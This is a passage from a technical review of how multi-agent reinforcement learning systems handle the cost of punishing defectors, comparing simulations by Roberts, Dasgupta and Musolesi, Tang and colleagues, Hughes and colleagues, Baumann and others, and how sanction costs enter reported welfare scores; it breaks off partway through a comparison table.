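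*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* reports a simulation in which evolving agents shared the cost in a similar way. In groups of five, the probability that an agent would punish a free rider rose from 10 per cent to about 20 per cent. At that rate, there was a 59 per cent chance that at least one of the other four agents would punish a free rider.

The incentive is simpler if every extra fine produces extra cooperation. Roberts assumes that free riders respond to fines in proportion, cooperating until they have given up as much by cooperating as they have lost in fines. If each act of cooperation has a net cost of c to the person who performs it, a fine of F leads to F / c such acts. If each act is worth b to every other member, punishing pays for itself when

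f < F × b / c.

In the token game b is 8 and c is 12, so each token spent on punishment returns 2 tokens to the punisher at k = 3 but only 0.67 at k = 1. A self-interested contributor punishes only if k exceeds 1.5. This fits the experiment by Egas and Riedl, where cooperation lasted only when the fee was low and the fine was high.

To test the condition, Roberts simulated ten linked populations of 3,000 agents. The agents played 20 rounds in groups of three and then reproduced in proportion to their payoffs. Every population started with free riders who never punished, and other strategies could arise only by mutation. The table shows the share of agents who eventually had the cooperative strategy, with the punisher's return per unit spent in brackets.

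| Group's return per unit contributed | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% (0.5) | 0.2% (1) | 96% (1.5) |
| 1.5 | 1% (1) | 93% (2) | 95% (3) |
| 2 | 81% (2) | 93% (4) | 94% (6) |

Cooperation took over in exactly the cells where punishers got back more than they spent. One of these is the top right cell, where each contributed unit produces one unit, shared among the three members. Contributing there doesn't benefit the group as a whole, so every fee and fine is a pure loss to it. Punishers still gain because they receive a third of whatever their targets contribute. Their gain is therefore not evidence that punishment is efficient.

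Punishers never took over completely. At k = 3 and a group return of 2, they levelled off at about half the population, because agents who left the punishing to others did equally well.

Two features of the simulation helped punishment succeed. First, free riders changed their behaviour during the game when others fined them. When Roberts removed this response, only about 1 per cent of agents cooperated and 0.1 per cent punished. Second, punishers inherited their strategy and could not stop punishing during the game, however much reward they lost. Learning agents can change both kinds of behaviour, so a punisher may stop punishing before the free rider stops free riding.

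### Why learners may stop punishing

Most of the learning agents described below use Q-learning. For each situation it can distinguish, a Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward from each available action. After acting, it updates the estimate for that action:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by acting at random.

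Suppose a contributor in the token game starts with equal estimates for punishing and not punishing, and α is 0.1. The first time it punishes, it pays 4 tokens. If the free rider carries on as before, the estimate for punishing falls 0.4 below the estimate for not punishing, and the contributor then punishes only when it explores.

Such occasional fines don't deter free riders. Free riding gains 12 tokens a round, so a fine of 15 makes contributing the better choice only if it follows free riding more than 80 per cent of the time. If each of the three contributors punishes at random in one round out of 100, the fine would have to be about 400 tokens. Free riders will therefore learn to contribute only if others already punish regularly, but punishing regularly raises an agent's own reward only if free riders respond to it.

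Even if agents fine a free rider often enough to change its behavior, they may not learn that the fines worked. Suppose the free rider learns to contribute over hundreds of rounds. Every other agent then earns 8 more tokens per round, whether or not it punishes in that round. Its reward estimates for punishing and not punishing both rise, but the estimate for punishing stays lower by the amount of the fee. An agent can learn that punishing is worth the fee only if the target responds soon enough for the agent to connect the response to the punishment.

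This problem can arise even without second-order free riding. Tang and colleagues gave a punishing action to two independent learners in the Coin Game, where each agent has its own colour of coin. An agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if it takes one of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Punishing subtracted 1.1 points from both the punisher and the target, so a punishment that prevented even one theft would have left the punisher better off. With only two agents, neither could leave the punishing to someone else. Agents trained with a standard actor-critic method, which learns a policy together with an estimate of future reward, still failed to learn to punish effectively and kept taking each other's coins. Tang and colleagues report that adding a punishing action to standard independent learning often fails this way in other games too.

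When a thief and a victim both learn from experience, the thief learns to stop stealing only if the victim keeps punishing for long enough, and the victim may learn to stop punishing first. MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, simulated Q-learning agents that reproduced according to their actual payoffs but learned from a separate reward, which natural selection could change. The agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong for them to unlearn. They also evolved a bias against theft, but it was weak enough that they could still learn to steal from agents that did not punish. An experiment with people found the same combination of flexible theft and persistent punishment.

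Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* that flexibility helps a player adapt to different opponents but can also lead to systematically poor choices in a competitive game. Which effect is stronger depends on how the players learn. In Roberts's simulation, free riders adapt during the game and punishers don't, a combination that favours punishment. Nothing stops an ordinary learning agent, whose training reward is its own payoff, from unlearning punishment.

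### Agents that receive a bonus for punishing defectors

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested whether a good reputation could instead make up for the reward a punisher loses. Their populations of five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and they ran each version 20 times. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward each action will bring. Each agent had separate networks for playing and punishing and, in some versions, a third for choosing partners.

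After each round, agents could punish. In direct punishment, the two partners could punish each other. In third-party punishment, an agent outside the pair decided whether to punish each of them. Some populations could do both. All agents could see one another's reputations. An agent's reputation rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator. In versions with partner selection, agents chose partners by reputation, and popular agents played more games.

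An agent paid a fee of 10 to impose a fine of only 3, so k was 0.3. An agent that punished a defector also received a bonus, which Dasgupta and Musolesi set at either 7 or 12.

| | Bonus of 7 | Bonus of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in reward from punishing a defector | −3 | +2 |
| Change in reward from punishing a cooperator | −10 | −10 |
| Change in the target's reward | −3 | −3 |
| Agents learned to punish | In no version | In every version |
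| Population converged to cooperation | In no version | In every version |

With the smaller bonus, a punisher immediately lost 3 units and could recover them only if its target reformed or its better reputation attracted valuable partners. Neither prospect kept agents punishing, even when they could choose partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner selection do not solve the second-order free-rider problem for these learners. The result could also arise because learners have difficulty connecting an immediate loss with a delayed benefit. A learner that never discovers the benefit will stop punishing whether or not others share in it.

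With the larger bonus, agents earned 2 units immediately each time they punished a defector, so they could profit without waiting for anyone to start cooperating. The experiment therefore shows that agents will learn to punish for immediate profit, but not that they will give up reward in return for later cooperation. Populations of 5 to 30 agents converged to cooperation at similar rates under this scheme, as one would expect when the punisher keeps the whole bonus.

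Two values of the bonus can't show exactly where behaviour changes. Agents might still punish at a small net loss, or might not punish even for a small profit. The fine was also unusually weak. With a more effective one, a punisher might have recovered a loss of 3 through its partner's later cooperation.

All the remaining results come from the profitable version. Populations with both direct and third-party punishment cooperated most and reached cooperation fastest, but received the lowest total reward. Populations with direct punishment cooperated least, yet those that could also choose partners had the highest total reward once behaviour had settled.

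The difference came largely from misdirected punishment. Under direct punishment, agents at first often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation and left many defectors. Agents therefore had many chances to practice punishing defectors for a net gain in reward. They began doing so more often after about episode 140, and cooperation rose rapidly from about episode 350. By episode 475, these populations punished less than any of the others and punished only defectors. About a tenth of the population continued to defect.

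Under third-party punishment, cooperation spread earlier and agents never completely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the early spread of cooperation left too few defectors for every agent to learn when punishing increased its net reward. Allowing both kinds of punishment doubled the opportunities to punish cooperators by mistake.

### What the bonus does to the total

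Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that direct punishment with partner selection is best for overall welfare. They base this on "societal reward", which they define as the total reward the population obtains in an episode. They don't say explicitly whether this total includes the bonus, but they describe the bonus as reward the punisher gains, so by their definition it does.

Punishing a defector then lowers the total by only 1, because the bonus of 12 offsets most of the actual sanction cost of 13 (a fee of 10 plus a fine of 3). Punishing a cooperator brings no bonus, so it lowers the total by the full 13.

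Köster and colleagues also rewarded punishers for enforcing a rule, but the reward equalled the target's loss, so the group's total still fell by the whole fee. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare their bonus to letting a punisher take the offender's property. But their offender loses only 3 units and the punisher receives 12, so at least 9 must come from elsewhere. If a treasury supplied those 9, punishing a defector would reduce everyone's combined total by 10 units.

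Counting the bonus exaggerates the advantage of populations that punish accurately. Suppose one population punishes ten defectors, while another punishes eight defectors and four cooperators. The losses are:

| | Ten defectors punished | Eight defectors and four cooperators punished |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the bonus counted | 10 | 60 |
| Loss without the bonus | 130 | 156 |

The accurate population still loses less without the bonus, but its lead falls from 50 units to 26. In the experiment itself, direct punishment might keep its lead, because the populations that used it punished least once behaviour had settled. But they also cooperated less, and their totals would include the full cost of punishing the remaining defectors. The ranking is plausible, but the reported totals don't establish it.

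They are even weaker evidence that punishment was efficient. Dasgupta and Musolesi found that agents with neither punishment nor partner selection all ended up defecting, so cooperation could add a good deal. But a total in which most of the sanctions are valued at 1 can't show whether cooperation added more than the sanctions destroyed.

### A small optional fee

In *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents on a grid played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent could cooperate, defect, or cooperate and punish, and it received no bonus for punishing. In the main simulations, a punisher gave up 0.1 to take 0.5 from each neighbour who defected, so k was 5. A plain cooperator in the same position avoided that loss. The learners saw only their own latest action, so they could not directly see whether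 a neighbour changed its behaviour after being punished.

When every agent used Q-learning, an optional fee of only a tenth of what a player earned from mutual cooperation almost eliminated punishers early on, and cooperators and defectors each made up about half the population. Defection then spread, but some cooperators began punishing and the spread stopped. Defectors still outnumbered cooperators at the end. An optional fee therefore does not always eliminate punishment among Q-learners.

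Fan and colleagues also added conformists, which tended to copy what most of their neighbours did and ignored payoffs, so a fee gave them no reason to stop punishing. Cooperation was highest when conformists made up about 40 per cent of the population. Conformists formed clusters that protected cooperators, and Q-learners around the edges punished nearby defectors. In these populations, a higher fee generally reduced cooperation and a larger fine increased it. When conformists made up 80 per cent, punishers tended to cluster together, where they had few defectors to punish, and the fee and the fine mattered less.

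The fee determines how much worse a punisher does than a plain cooperator, and the fine determines how well defectors do, so both affect how the population changes. Nguyen and colleagues varied them separately in their grid model with peer and institutional incentives, reasoning that only the fee drives this change because it alone determines how much worse punishers do than other players. In their own results, however, a larger peer fine could keep some cooperation alive where a smaller one could not.

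### A compulsory fee

In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), agents cannot refuse to punish. The 10,000 Q-learners, on a 100 by 100 grid, choose only whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. In each round, every cooperator has a 20 per cent chance of punishing all the defectors next to it, and pays a fee for each one. It can avoid the fee only by defecting or by having only cooperators as neighbours. Second-order free riding, where an agent cooperates but leaves the punishing to others, is therefore impossible, and the fee is in effect a tax on cooperating near defectors.

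Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.1 and the cooperator loses 0.1. Without punishment, defecting therefore earns 0.1 more in each game, or 0.4 over four games. With punishment, if payoffs from the four games are added together, the immediate advantage of cooperating is on average

−0.4 + 0.2 × (F × C − f × D),

where C and D are the numbers of cooperating and defecting neighbours. The table shows this advantage for a fine of 1.

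| Cooperating neighbours | No punishment | Fee of 0 | Fee of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The fee makes no difference among four cooperators, because there is nobody to punish, but among four defectors a fee of 0.5 doubles the loss from cooperating. A compulsory fee therefore does the most harm when cooperation is rare and needs to spread.

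These are only immediate payoffs, but the agents also count future rewards, with γ at 0.9. About 47 per cent of them cooperated without any punishment, although defecting always gave a higher payoff in the current round. When the fee was low, larger fines raised cooperation gradually. When it was high, weak fines reduced cooperation almost to zero, and it stayed there until the fine was large enough, then jumped suddenly. At a fee of 0.4, cooperation died out with fines of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, but recovered to a high level with fines of 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65.

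This also affects welfare, because in this game the average payoff per player per game, before fees and fines, equals the cooperation rate. Players therefore earn an average of about 0.47 per game without punishment and almost nothing once cooperation has collapsed. Nearly all of that loss comes from the missing cooperation, because hardly any cooperators are left to impose fines. If cooperation takes over instead, there are few defectors to fine. With 1 per cent of actions random, about one player in 200 would defect by chance. At a fee of 0.5 and a fine of 1, punishing these defectors would reduce payoffs by about 0.006 per player per round, compared with about 4 earned from the games.

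Near the threshold, the same fine and fee could lead to either outcome. At a fine of 1 and a fee of 0.525, cooperation first declined in every run that Zhao and colleagues illustrate. In some runs, the remaining cooperators then formed small clusters that grew, merged and took over the grid, while in others they died out. Zhao and colleagues compare this process to droplets forming when a gas condenses. When they started one population with a round patch of cooperators at a fee of 0.5, the patch kept expanding.

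The agents' estimates explain why clusters matter. In a run where cooperation survived, agents eventually preferred to cooperate if at least two players in their neighbourhood, counting themselves, had cooperated, and to defect otherwise. An isolated cooperator therefore soon gave up, while agents at the edge of a cluster usually had enough cooperators around them to continue.

Zhao and colleagues held the fine at 1 while they raised the fee from 0 to 1 and then lowered it again. At some fees, cooperation also depended on whether the fee had been rising or falling. A fee low enough to sustain cooperation may therefore be too high for cooperation to recover once it has collapsed, or to start in a new population.

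### Which decision the fee changes

A fee for punishing can also reduce an agent's reward when the agent has no choice about whether to punish. In Tang and colleagues' method, each agent has a network that estimates how harmful another agent's action was, and a formula that converts this estimate into a punishment. The policy trained on the agent's reward selects only the agent's actions in the underlying game.

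They tested the method in a repeated public goods game with five agents, where contributing 1 unit returns 0.6 to the contributor, a net loss of 0.4. An agent's expected fee for punishing is the same whether or not it contributes, so the fee doesn't affect which choice is better for it. Contributing becomes better once the other four agents' combined fines for not contributing exceed 0.4, an average of 0.1 each.

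In simulations by Tang and colleagues, all agents contributed when the fine was at least 0.3, at every fee up to 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, they all contributed only when the fee was 0.4 or less. The researchers attribute the failures at higher fees to weak deterrence combined with a fee that makes cooperation harder to learn. Large fees may have this effect because they depend on what other agents do, which makes the reward more erratic and obscures the small advantage of contributing.

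In each of these designs the fee comes out of the training reward, but agents have different ways of avoiding it:

| | What an agent can do to avoid the fee | What a higher fee discourages directly |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Decline to punish | Punishing, unless the bonus exceeds the fee |
| Fan and colleagues | Cooperate without punishing, or defect | Punishing |
| Zhao and colleagues | Defect | Cooperating near defectors |
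| Tang and colleagues' method | Nothing, since a formula decides | Neither, though it can disrupt learning |

The reason cooperation falls when the fee rises therefore depends on the design. Agents in the model of Zhao and colleagues could not leave the punishing to others, so this second-order free riding can't explain a fall there. It is possible only in the designs of Dasgupta and Musolesi and of Fan and colleagues. Only Fan and colleagues obtained lasting punishment from Q-learners without paying a bonus for it. Their fee was one fifth the size of the fine, whereas for the agents that did not punish in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, punishing would have brought a net loss as large as the fine. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show how high an optional fee can go before learners stop paying it. A direct test would use one game and one learning method, pay no bonus,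 and raise the fee in small steps while recording punishment, cooperation and net welfare.

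## Training methods that address the cost of punishing

An agent that loses reward each time it punishes may stop before the agents it punishes have learned to cooperate. Designers have tried to prevent this in four ways: rewarding the agent for punishing, giving it preferences that outweigh the lost reward, having a central planner set the incentives, and using a fixed rule to decide when to punish. Each can produce cooperation, but with some the group still bears the full cost of the sanctions, and published scores often omit that cost.

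### Paying the punisher

The simplest way to subsidise punishment is to give the punisher the fine. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, trained Q-learners to play a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose whether to cooperate and which action to penalise, then met a random partner. If the partner had taken the penalised action, the penalty moved from the partner's reward to the agent's. Agents paid no fee to punish, so they could never lose by doing it, and the group as a whole lost nothing.

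Penalties raised cooperation from low, unstable levels to above 90 per cent in populations of up to 128 agents, and larger penalties produced more cooperation.

But when punishers keep the fine, they gain from punishing cooperators too. In a population of 64 with a penalty of 160, the agents settled into roughly the groups below. The last column is calculated from each group's size.

| Number of agents | Own action | Action they penalised | Average income from penalties per round |
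|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Cooperate | Defection | 10 |
| 10 | Cooperate | Cooperation | 150 |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperation | 152 |

Agents still did better by cooperating, because cooperators were penalised in about 22 per cent of rounds and defectors in about 79 per cent. But each of the 50 agents in the first row could have earned about 140 more per round by penalising cooperation instead. If enough of them had switched, cooperators would have lost more than defectors and cooperation would have collapsed.

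The agents probably failed to switch because they had almost stopped experimenting. At first, when many others defected and penalising defection brought high rewards, they chose entirely at random, but by the end they made only one random choice in 10,000. Schmid and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their two-player game, where cooperation also lasted without being a stable equilibrium. Agents that kept exploring might eventually have found the penalty that brought higher rewards.

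Köster and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a bounty only for hits on agents that have broken a taboo. The group still loses 20 points when a hit is correct, and it loses 55 when the agent hit has broken no rule.

The taboo in this environment covers a poisonous berry. A berry is normally worth 4 points, but starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous one, every berry it eats is worth only 1. Preventing one poisoning therefore saves 3 points on each of those berries. It takes 7 such berries to make up for a correct hit and 19 for a misdirected one.

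Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, because it took effect too long after they ate it, but populations with the taboo did learn. Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. At first this only increased violations and punishment, but the extra practice made agents better at enforcing and obeying both rules. In the middle of training, populations with two taboos had a higher collective return than those with one, even after fees and fines were subtracted, though this advantage had disappeared by the end. Some populations with one taboo also went back to punishing agents that had broken no rule, which didn't happen with two.

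A bounty like this needs an environment that marks every violation. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the agents work out the rule from one another's behaviour. In its classifier norm model, each agent has a second network, a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The classifier learns from a public record of every opportunity to punish and whether the agent took it.

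An agent that punishes receives a bonus if its classifier gives a probability of at least 50 per cent that the group would punish too, and a penalty twice as large otherwise. Both are pseudo-rewards, which the designer adds to the training reward and which correspond to nothing in the environment. A punisher loses only time, since it can't move or plant while it fires. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

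Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two environments. In one, 16 agents can replant berries in any of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. The group does best by settling on one colour, but planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the other, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean before apples will grow well. The model raised the collective return in both. This return subtracts the points that punished agents lost and leaves out the pseudo-rewards, so they can't have inflated it.

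The agents fired about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so they must have earned more by punishing different behaviour, not by punishing less. The ordinary learners also had the beam, and often fired it just to compete for food. The comparison therefore favours coordinated over uncoordinated punishment, but does not test whether agents without a beam would have done better than either. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that the effort of maintaining norms is a deadweight loss and may not always be worthwhile.

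The agents also had no way to choose a good norm. In training, the classifier gives equal weight to punishments and to missed opportunities to punish, so it predicts punishment wherever agents punish more often than average. Small chance patterns early in training can then become norms. Some populations settled on blue berries, although every agent preferred either red or green.

### When agents collect the bonus instead of solving the task

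The same feedback can make punishment an end in itself. If agents happen to punish nearly everything, their classifiers learn this pattern, and each further punishment earns the bonus.

Tang and colleagues trained two agents with a version of the classifier norm model in the Coin Game. Both agents ended up punishing every action, collecting pseudo-rewards but never learning to collect coins. Tang and colleagues also tested Schmid and colleagues' method in games about clearing snow, hunting stags and foraging. The agents neglected the rewards from the game itself, and in all three games they did worse than ordinary learners that had a punishing action but no bonus.

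An untrained agent can easily learn to earn the bonus for punishing before it learns the task. To earn a point from a coin, it has to recognise the coin, walk to it and connect the reward with the steps that led there, but to earn a bonus it may only have to fire at a neighbour. If the agent finds a coin once in 20 steps but can earn a bonus of the same size every second step, it will learn to punish first, and the more time it spends punishing, the less it practises finding coins.

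Two agents could also take turns breaking a rule and punishing each other for it. The pair profits from the punishments if the bonus is larger than the fee and fine together, a condition that a designer can check before training:

| Scheme | Bonus | Fee plus fine | Pair's gain per punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty for breaking a taboo | 35 | 55 | −20 |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi's larger bonus | 12 | 13 | −1 |
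| Penalty paid to the punisher | Equal to the fine | Equal to the fine | 0 |

The classifier norm model doesn't fit neatly into this table, because a first hit freezes the target instead of taking points from it. In the cleaning game the bonus is 1, the value of an apple. An agent that can already find apples misses several while frozen for 25 steps, but a beginner misses almost none. The incentive to trade punishments is therefore greatest at the start of training, when agents are forming their habits.

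Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps in the cleaning game, because with further training the collective return rose sharply and then collapsed. They suggest that stray shots may have kept hitting cooperators until the classifier learned to recommend punishing them, or that agents may have stopped free riding so completely that the classifier lost the ability to recognise it. When the researchers used a smaller bonus, setting both it and the penalty at 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple, the agents earned a little less than with the larger bonus but still more than ordinary learners.

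### Agents that dislike inequality

Instead of paying agents for each punishment, Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents want. They adapted a model that economists use to explain why people reject unfair outcomes. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from the reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. The first sum is how far others are ahead of the agent, and α is the strength of its envy. The second is how far the agent is ahead of others, and β is the strength of its guilt. Agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so inside the sums the researchers replace each reward with a running total in which older rewards gradually fade. The strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

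Envy makes an agent very willing to use the punishment beam, which carries a fee of 1 for the punisher and a fine of 50 for the target. Suppose four of the five agents are level and one is L apples ahead. With α at 5, an envious agent loses 1.25 × L to envy at each step. If it hits the leader, it loses 1 to the fee and 3.75 to envy, because it falls 1 behind each of the other three level agents. The hit is worthwhile within a single step if L is above 3.8, so a lead of four apples is enough to make an agent destroy 51 apples' worth of reward.

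In Harvest, where agents must leave some apples on the field so that more will grow, one envious agent in five was enough to prevent overharvesting. The envious agent fines the agents that get ahead by picking fastest, so the fines come at about the time and place of the damage. The fined agents can avoid further fines by picking less, which lets more apples grow, and nobody else has to learn anything new. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, effective policing did not develop.

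Envy did not help in Cleanup, where apples grow only if agents remove waste from a distant river. Agents can learn from fines that eating apples near an envious neighbour is dangerous, but fines don't teach them to clean the river, a separate skill they have to discover for themselves. Hughes and colleagues add that policing can develop only if agents learn to defect before they learn to cooperate, as they do in Harvest but not in Cleanup.

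Guilt worked better in Cleanup. A guilty agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its discomfort by cleaning, which produces more apples for the others to eat. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently, and the group earned a high return without losing much to fines. Guilt needs no punishment, so it has no sanction cost. But it worked only when a large share of the group felt it, because selfish agents can easily exploit guilty ones.

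Both preferences require agents to know what everyone else is earning. Human drivers or competing companies may be unable or unwilling to share this information, so Vinitsky and colleagues designed agents that need to see only one another's sanctions.

### Agents that copy their peers

Envy gives an agent a reason to pay the fee. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, rely instead on homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate. They train agents that behave alike in the game to punish and reward alike. (They also write that the punishment used by Hughes and colleagues costs nobody except its target, but the supplement to that earlier paper lists the fee of 1.)

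They first work out why punishment disappears in a simple public goods game, where an agent can contribute, defect, stay out, or contribute and also punish defectors. For a learner that follows the gradient of its expected reward, the difference between the pull towards punishing and the pull towards only contributing is

−f × D,

where D is the expected number of defectors among the other agents. This is negative as long as anyone might defect. With their fee of 0.35 and three expected defectors, an agent does 1.05 worse by punishing than by only contributing. Every learner therefore drifts away from punishing, and once the punishers are gone, defection returns.

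Homophily draws contributors towards whatever most of them do. If most of them punish, this pull can outweigh the fee for punishing and keep them punishing. If most don't, it makes the remaining punishers give up sooner and makes it harder for punishment to get started.

Dong and colleagues also tried the idea in Cleanup and Harvest, where agents could reward or fine one another at a cost to the giver of a tenth of the amount. In Cleanup, the agents learned stable cooperation within about 5 million steps, and removing the pressure to conform markedly reduced performance. By the end, the agents eating apples were rewarding those that cleaned. Much of this cooperation may therefore have come from low-cost rewards, so it is weaker evidence about punishment.

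### A planner that pays for incentives

A central planner removes the second-order free rider, as the institutions in models of imitating populations do. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, trained a planner that watches two learners play and adds points to their rewards or takes points away. The planner also has to learn, and its incentives affect the game only by changing how the players learn. It therefore looks one learning step ahead, and maximises

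V(θ + Δθ) − c × ‖Vᵖ‖.

V is the players' total reward from the original game, θ is the current settings of their policies, and Δθ is the change after their next learning step. Vᵖ lists the extra reward each player can expect from the planner, and ‖Vᵖ‖ is the overall size of these amounts, whether they are bonuses or fines. The weight c sets how heavily the planner is penalized for using them. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) had already proposed this kind of penalty.

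The players initially cooperated 25 per cent of the time. They played 4,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken (which has the same structure as the snowdrift game) or Stag Hunt, where a player does best by matching the other's choice. The table shows how often both players cooperated at the end.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
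| With a planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 rounds after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Only Stag Hunt needed no further incentives, because once both players cooperate in that game, neither gains by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner has to maintain a threat for as long as the game lasts.

Because the planner was charged for the incentives it handed out, it learned to start with bonuses and switch to fines once cooperation was common. A 1-point bonus for cooperating and a 1-point fine for defecting give a player the same reason to cooperate, but their average cost depends on how many players cooperate. At a cooperation rate of 25 per cent, the bonus costs 0.25 points per player per round and the fine costs 0.75. At 99 per cent, the bonus costs 0.99 and the fine 0.01. As the planner made the switch, the amount it handed out in each round fell towards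 zero, because it rarely had to fine anyone.

Baumann set c at only 0.0002, so a full point of incentives counted as a loss of 0.0002 points. At a realistic cost, this planner would have done nothing, because it looks ahead only one learning step. At the start of the prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of 1 point for one player costs 0.25 points but raises the expected total reward after one step by only about 0.0007 points. The benefit grows to about 4 points a round, but this takes thousands of steps. An individual learner has much the same difficulty when it bears a cost now for cooperation that comes later.

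The results nevertheless suggest that, in the prisoner's dilemma, the players would have finished well ahead even if every point of incentives were counted as a loss. The incentives averaged 0.77 points a round, while the players' total reward rose from 2.02 to 5.98 points by the end.

That planner knew exactly how the players' expected rewards depended on their policies. When the planner had to estimate this from experience instead, both players cooperated only 61 per cent of the time and the incentives averaged 3.31 points a round. If the two players were equally cooperative, their total reward rose by about 3.1 points, so the incentives would have cancelled the whole gain if they were pure waste.

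Baumann also tried a planner that could only move reward from one player to the other, which costs the group nothing. Mutual cooperation still reached 91 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 99 per cent in Chicken, but averaged only 69 per cent in Stag Hunt, with large differences between runs. The most useful incentives in Stag Hunt make mutual cooperation better for both players or mutual defection worse for both, and transfers between players can do neither.

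### Punishing only when it works

The remaining approach keeps both the fee and the fine but takes the decision to punish away from the trained policy. In Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, the method of Tang and colleagues, agent i learns from the reward

rᵢ − f × Σ wᵢⱼ − F × Σ wⱼᵢ.

Here rᵢ is agent i's reward from the environment and wᵢⱼ, a number from 0 to 1, is how strongly it punishes agent j. The first sum covers the punishments it gives, and the second covers those it receives.

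A separate network sets the strength of each punishment. The researchers train it to predict which of the other agent's possible actions would hurt agent i most, then freeze it before they train the policy. The network gives each action a probability, which is higher for more harmful actions. An action counts as defection if its probability exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible actions, and its punishment is proportional to its probability. In a public goods game that allowed partial contributions, agents punished contributing nothing at full strength and two partial contributions at strengths of 0.79 and 0.70. They did not punish a full contribution.

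A second rule decides how often to punish. It divides time into windows of equal length, numbered from 0, and checks whether the other agent defected less often than before. A window counts as a failure if defection is still common and has either not fallen since the previous window or stayed close to its earlier average. In window m, the probability of punishing a defection is

1 − (number of failed windows so far) / (m − 1).

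The first two windows count as successes whatever happens. Against an agent that always defects, the probability of punishing is therefore 1 in the first three windows, then 1/2, 1/3, and so on. Over 100 windows, this adds up to about seven windows' worth of punishment.

Some spatial models also make punishment conditional. In models that Tang and colleagues mention, a player's decision can depend on how its payoff compares with its neighbours' average. A player can learn from this comparison that it is doing badly, but not whether its earlier punishments changed anyone's behaviour.

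The rule could be weak against an agent that learns, because others almost stop punishing a defector that holds out for long enough. A defector that discovered this would have a reason to hold out. In the simulations of theft by MacGlashan and colleagues, evolution favoured punishers that kept punishing even when thieves persisted. Tang and colleagues tested their method against opponents that always defected and others that learned, but the fixed defectors couldn't exploit the rule and the learners gave in instead of holding out.

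A short calculation for the five-agent public goods game confirms that the fee doesn't affect whether an agent should contribute. Each contribution of 1 pays every agent 0.6. Let p be the probability that each of the others contributes, and b the fee an agent expects to pay for punishing them. If the other four punish every defection in full, the agent's expected reward is

- 2.4 × p + 0.6 − 1 − b if it contributes
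- 2.4 × p − 4 × F − b if it doesn't.

The difference in favour of contributing is 4 × F − 0.4. The fee b cancels because the learner chooses only whether to contribute. In the model of Dong and colleagues, the learner chooses whether to punish, so the fee is the difference between its two options.

The calculation compares average rewards, but a learner has to estimate these from experience, so the calculation is consistent with the failures in the simulations that combined a fine of 0.2 with a high fee.

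The group still loses the punishment fee even when agents ignore it in their decisions. Tang and colleagues set both the fee and the fine at 0.7 points in their main public goods experiment, so each full-strength punishment destroys 1.4 points. If four agents punish a lone defector at full strength, the group loses 5.6 points. A defector that starts contributing adds 2 points a round, so the group needs three rounds to recover. One punishment would have been enough, since the fine of 0.7 exceeds the 0.4 that an agent saves by not contributing, and the group would have recovered the 1.4 points in a single round. But the agents apply their formulas separately and have no way to divide the punishment among themselves.

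In the Coin Game, preventing one theft makes up for the punisher's own loss from punishing, but not for the two agents' combined loss. A punishment takes 2.2 points from the two agents combined, and preventing a theft gains them 2 points if the coin's owner then takes the coin, so a punishment must prevent at least two thefts to produce a combined net gain.

### Scores that leave out sanction costs

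These methods also differ in how much of the sanction cost reaches the published results.

| Method | What happens to the fee | What the main score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty paid to the punisher | There is no fee | All rewards, with transfers cancelling out |
| Bounty for breaking a taboo | The bounty exceeds it | All rewards, after fees and fines |
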